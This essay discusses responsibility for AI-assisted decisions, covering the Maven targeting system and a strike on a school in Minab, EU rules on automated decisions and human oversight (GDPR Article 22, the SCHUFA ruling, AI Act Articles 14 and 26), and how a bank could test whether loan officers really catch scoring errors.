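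The rules for strikes changed in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's. The military kept Maven under Biden, so the fall suggests that presidents' policies affected the number of strikes more than the software did. Trump was also in office for almost half of the "before" period.

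New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that records with broad criteria for inclusion can attribute other countries' strikes to the US. The Pentagon also seldom discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare AI-assisted strikes with unassisted ones.

Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and claims only that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim. They don't show that Maven increased harm, and the looser rules could have hidden a small benefit. But anyone who says that AI makes strikes more precise needs evidence, which these records don't provide.

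### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

The best argument for these tools is that people miss things because they can't read every report or compare every pair of satellite images, as software can. Before the Minab strike, the facts that would have saved the school were available in a disconnected database, in commercial images and on the school's website.

In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the people inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who acted on the detection misjudged who was in it. A tool that only improves detection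 gives people more opportunities to make that mistake.

Palantir added a more promising function to Maven after the Minab strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that new tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Palantir built the tools within months, which suggests they were technically possible before the war, but nobody has published how many bad targets they catch.

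Its mistakes would also be less harmful. If it wrongly questions 50 targets out of 1,000, staff have 50 records to check again, whereas children die if a tool wrongly recommends one school. But the person who receives the warning must have the time and authority to remove the target, and the Kenyan clinical officers who left so many red alerts unanswered show that a correct warning may not be enough. The new function also gives reviewers better reason to hold the expectation that may have misled them before, so they could relax too much again unless they know what share of stale records it misses.

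Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that reducing civilian casualties requires tools designed for that purpose, not just tools that identify targets faster. By the same reasoning, it also requires people whose job is to use those tools. The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether the civilian-harm team would have questioned the Minab site. But the team's normal work included mapping a target's civilian surroundings, which seems as likely as any other step to have revealed a school.

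### Who has been said to answer for it

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or a software engineer. Commanders had the authority to reject the target or ask for another check. Their defence would be that they didn't know about the school, but that excuse is weaker when their own military had recorded the changes and officials had chosen to plan without the staff most likely to ask about civilians.

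Some critics blame more senior officials. In November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie filed articles of impeachment against Hegseth, whom he accuses of causing the deaths at Minab by dismantling the rules that protected civilians, according to ABNA's *Thomas Massie affirme que Pete Hegseth pourrait quitter ses fonctions*. Trump defended Hegseth. Whoever set the timetable and cut the civilian-harm teams decided how much checking each target would get, though they did not choose the school. They seem to bear more responsibility than a lawyer or imagery specialist who had too many files and too little time.

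Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. This fairly describes where the error arose, but it is too broad to hold anyone to account. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 had noticed the problem. The people who did not connect the system where the analyst logged them to the targeting database, or who were supposed to keep the site's classification current, have more to explain.

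Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If Maven processed the data as designed and the contract left data quality to the government, the company has a reasonable defence against the charge that its product malfunctioned. Its position is weaker if its staff knew that users expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and did not correct them. Former senior officers who work for Palantir help to keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. They were well placed to hear about such a misunderstanding, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

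Anthropic's share of the responsibility would depend on what Claude did. No published account shows that Claude handled the Minab file. If it only summarised documents that contained the old classification, the error was already in its sources. If it drafted a legal justification that a lawyer then approved without looking further, there would be a stronger case for questioning Anthropic, and a stronger case against whoever decided to use a language model in that way.

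Answering any of these questions requires a record of what the software recommended and what each person did with it. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The military may not always be able to answer, since a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that same month that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The two organisations had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting.

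## European law on human oversight, and who answers for an assisted decision

For civilian uses, European law tries to ensure that a person can reject what a machine recommends. This protects people only if that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which the law largely assumes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act of 2024 sets out what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do.

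### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

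The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as the makers of COMPAS had in Loomis's case. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

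On that view, nobody could have given her a full explanation. SCHUFA had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know. The Court thought this gap would let companies get round Article 22. It ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank turns down almost everyone whose score is too low. When a score counts as a decision, the agency must meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 and give people meaningful information about how it reached the score. The German court doubted that national law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

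The ruling gives more weight to the score's influence than to who makes the final decision, which is more realistic. But influence is hard to prove. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score blindly, or they may have been ready to refuse 95 of those people anyway because of their debts. Only a comparison with decisions made without the score would show which. Virginia's judges, by contrast, departed from their tool so often that it would be hard to call the score the decision. Whether a score counts as the decision could therefore vary between offices that use the same software.

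The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22 that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. For now, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it.

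### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for judging creditworthiness or ranking job applicants. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

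- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the consequences of naming a psychological bias in a statute. They describe responsibility as unevenly divided between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The supplier must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but has no say over how many cases each of them must handle in a day. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training in judging AI output.

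The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch.

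The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, although both may mistake the same lookalike for the suspect. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

None of this applies to armed forces. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the official reason, which is that international law is a more suitable framework for military uses. If a European army had used software like Maven to select the school in Minab as a target, Article 14 would not have covered the people who reviewed that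 choice. The boundary is unclear for civilian agencies, because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates in the table, except the GDPR's, come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

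| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | May 2018 |
| AI Act: first prohibited practices, and measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for credit scoring, hiring and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
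| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before these dates | 2 August 2030 |

Organisations must already take steps to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, but under the July regulation they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Some systems will be exempt from the oversight rules even after 2027. If a private bank starts using a scoring system before 2 December 2027, the rules will not apply to that system until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch systems before the deadline and change them little afterwards. But scoring models go out of date, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

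The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. This article was not postponed, but the rules defining which systems are high-risk were, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on this right before December 2027.

### Two hundred loans a day

Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications and recommends an answer to each, and an officer signs off on 200 a day. At two minutes each, this takes her six hours and forty minutes. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline is moving to December 2027, so the bank has a year to find out whether she is really overseeing the software.

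On paper, she may already be, since she has had the training, knows about automation bias and can overturn any recommendation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document oversight tend to produce an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Two minutes is long enough to read a score and a few figures, but not to phone an employer or compare payslips with bank statements. But two minutes is only an average, and she might clear 180 simple applications in a minute each and spend eleven minutes on each of the other 20. The table compares three officers who spend the same total time on the 200 applications, about 10 of which the software gets wrong.

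| | Time per application | Recommendations overturned | Software's errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 minutes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 minutes | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| Carla | 1 minute for 180, 11 minutes for 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Ana's signature doesn't change any decisions, so the bank would do equally well without her. Ben overturns nine correct recommendations for every error he catches, so applicants would be better off if he did nothing. Only Carla improves the decisions. She disagrees with the recommendations as often as Ben does, so that rate can't distinguish them. It only limits how many errors each could have caught, since an officer can't catch more errors than the recommendations they overturn. How they spend their time is more revealing, but a slow officer may be careful or just distracted.

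Planted errors give a more direct test. The bank adds invented applications to the queue, some with a deliberate mistake, such as another person's score. It knows the right answer to these, whereas it never learns whether the real people it refused would have repaid. Two a day would take 1% of the officer's time and give about 40 results a month. If she caught 30 of the 40, her true detection rate would probably lie between about 60% and 86%.

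The bank also has to count the correct recommendations she overturns. If she catches three-quarters of the software's ten daily errors but overturns 5% of its 190 correct recommendations, she makes about 7.5 helpful changes a day and 9.5 harmful ones. At that catch rate, she improves the decisions only if she overturns fewer than about 4% of the correct recommendations. The bank could measure this by giving her invented applications with correct recommendations.

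*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works, and treats the choice among them as open for regulators. Planting errors would be a fairly cheap way to run such an experiment, although someone has to keep inventing mistakes that officers don't recognise as tests.

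Without such evidence, 200 approvals at a steady two minutes each look more like routine sign-offs than oversight. The records could also matter before 2027. If officers hardly ever overturn a low score, that supports the argument that the score is the decision, and Article 22 already applies to such decisions.

### Whether officials catch the errors

Governments also rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland and Texas are among the American states that include it in new rules for public agencies. Spatola's own research suggests that the format of the software's help affects whether review works. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors.

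A benefits office that introduced direct answers might therefore see claims move faster in the first week and not discover the missed errors until people complained months later. Spatola gives no figures, so the size of the loss is unclear, and experiments on judgement tasks can't show how often officials miss errors in real files. Even so, offices should repeat any test they give just after training, because an official who passes it then may fail it after six months of receiving mostly correct answers.

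Explanations help if they are easy to check, as with the law school questions, but a Stanford analysis that Spatola cites found that users also need a reason to check them. A loan officer would probably skip a list of forty weighted factors, because checking it would take her longer than judging the application herself.

Ruschemeier and Hondrich, whom Spatola also cites, argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally makes. This is a fair criticism of Article 22, which applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court partly addressed it by considering how strongly people rely on a score.

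Evidence from officials handling real cases is scarce. The best of it comes from courts, where the problem is often that judges rely on the algorithm too little. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did no better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Suppose the software confuses a loan applicant with a debtor of the same name. The officer signs the refusal, and the applicant loses the house she was about to buy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame for such harm.

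1. Blame requires control and knowledge.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it meets after leaving its makers.
3. Its makers therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case, and neither can the people who operate it.
4. So it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm.

The argument is weak where it moves from particular cases to blame in general. The bank can't know which applicants the software will get wrong today, but if it has measured an error rate of 5%, it knows there will be about ten. That is enough to make it answerable for giving an officer two minutes to find them. The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to design machines and assign responsibility for them.

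Matthias's argument is stronger when a machine fails in a way that careful testing gave nobody reason to expect. Even then, the bank can correct the decision and compensate the applicant without anyone deserving blame, much as an insurer pays for storm damage. The gap would be only in blame, which matters to people who want someone to admit a wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and its makers, because blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving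 the pilots with confusing readings and a kind of manual flying they rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated those mistakes as the whole explanation.

Article 14 could produce the same result in a bank. It requires that somebody be able to override the software, so after a mistake there will always be somebody who could have overridden it. The mock jurors were harsh towards radiologists who disagreed with AI, which suggests how a court might treat that person. Article 26 offers some protection by requiring that overseers receive the necessary support, which could reasonably be read to include time.

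Records of how many planted errors officers catch would help to divide the blame. If officers throughout the bank catch 30% at two minutes per application and 80% at six, the pace explains most of the misses, and whoever set it should answer for them. If one officer catches 30% while colleagues with the same time and training catch 80%, the fault is more likely to be hers.

A manager could reply that six minutes per application would take three times as many officers, and that applicants would wait longer or pay more. That may justify the faster pace, but the bank has then chosen to accept more errors in return for cheaper loans, and it should defend that choice instead of pointing to the officer's signature. Even at that pace, the officer should notice what a person can notice in two minutes, tell her managers if two minutes isn't enough, and refuse to certify checks she has not made.

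### Whether better abilities bring greater duties

Working with a machine might also increase someone's responsibility, rather than reducing it. Nicole Vincent's *Enhancing Responsibility* (2013) starts from the idea that responsibility depends on mental capacity. We excuse small children and people with severe dementia because they lack certain abilities, and we expect more of children as they grow up. If responsibility increases with ability up to the normal level, perhaps it keeps increasing when a drug or device takes someone beyond that level.

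One objection is that responsibility may require only a certain level of ability, and ability beyond that level may not add to it. A brilliant accountant who steals is no guiltier than an average one, because both understood that it was theft. This seems right for deliberate wrongs, but when people cause harm by overlooking something, what they could have noticed matters. A radiologist who can see a shadow that colleagues can't has less excuse for missing it.

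Ability also creates few duties by itself and mainly adds to the duties of roles people already have. A dermatologist with unusually sharp eyesight must use it when examining patients, but someone else with the same eyesight doesn't have to inspect strangers on the bus for skin cancer.

Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber, in *With Cognitive Enhancement Comes Great Responsibility?* (2015), ask whether people in some jobs could also have a duty to enhance themselves. One example is a surgeon who could take a drug to stay alert through a long night operation. The case for a duty is strongest if the benefit to patients is large and well established and the burden on the surgeon is small. The case is much weaker for brain implants than for software warnings, because an employee can't remove an implant after work.

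If people are held responsible for more when a tool shows them more, they may avoid using it. A loan officer might switch off a tool that detects confused identities so that nobody could say she had been warned. But people can be responsible for their own ignorance. Switching off a reliable tool that takes only a few seconds is careless in itself, though declining to use one that is unproven or constantly raises false alarms may be sensible.

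### How the answer depends on what the tool did

The same loan officer could use three different tools. One gathers the payslips and bank statements she used to collect by hand, and she reaches the same decisions in half the time. She remains fully responsible, because the reasons for those decisions are as much hers as before. But employers usually fill saved time with more work. If the bank doubles her caseload and she starts to skim, the tool no longer merely speeds up her decisions. The bank then shares responsibility for any extra errors, even though the software works correctly.

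Another tool warns her that an applicant's record may belong to someone else. She would have missed this without the tool, so she now has less excuse for refusing the loan without checking. How much less excuse she has depends on how many warnings are false, as with the alarms about soldiers. If she receives 50 a day and only two are correct, she can't investigate them all when she has two minutes for each review. If the bank sends her every possible warning, it has a record to defend itself with, but she learns little from the warnings.

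The third tool recommends a refusal, and the officer adopts it. She shares responsibility with the people who built the tool and those who required her to use it, but that doesn't necessarily reduce her own share, because two people who could each have prevented a harm may both be fully to blame. An officer with ample time who ignores an obvious mix-up is no less careless because the supplier was careless too. Her responsibility does shrink if she had no practical way to check the recommendation, or if the supplier hid a known fault from her.

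Following the software is the better decision for applicants if it is right more often than the bank employee and she has nothing to add. She then answers mainly for her choice to trust it, and whoever vouched for its accuracy answers for that claim. She still owes the applicant a reason for the refusal, and the software's good track record is not a reason. If neither the bank nor the agency can give one, the applicant is in the same position as the woman who complained about SCHUFA.

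The officer may not know which of these tools she has in effect been using. If she sees a low score first and then finds worrying details in the file, she may believe that the details persuaded her. She can't tell from memory whether the score influenced her. The bank could test this by hiding the score on ten random applications a day, recording her decisions, and comparing them with the ones she makes when she can see the score.
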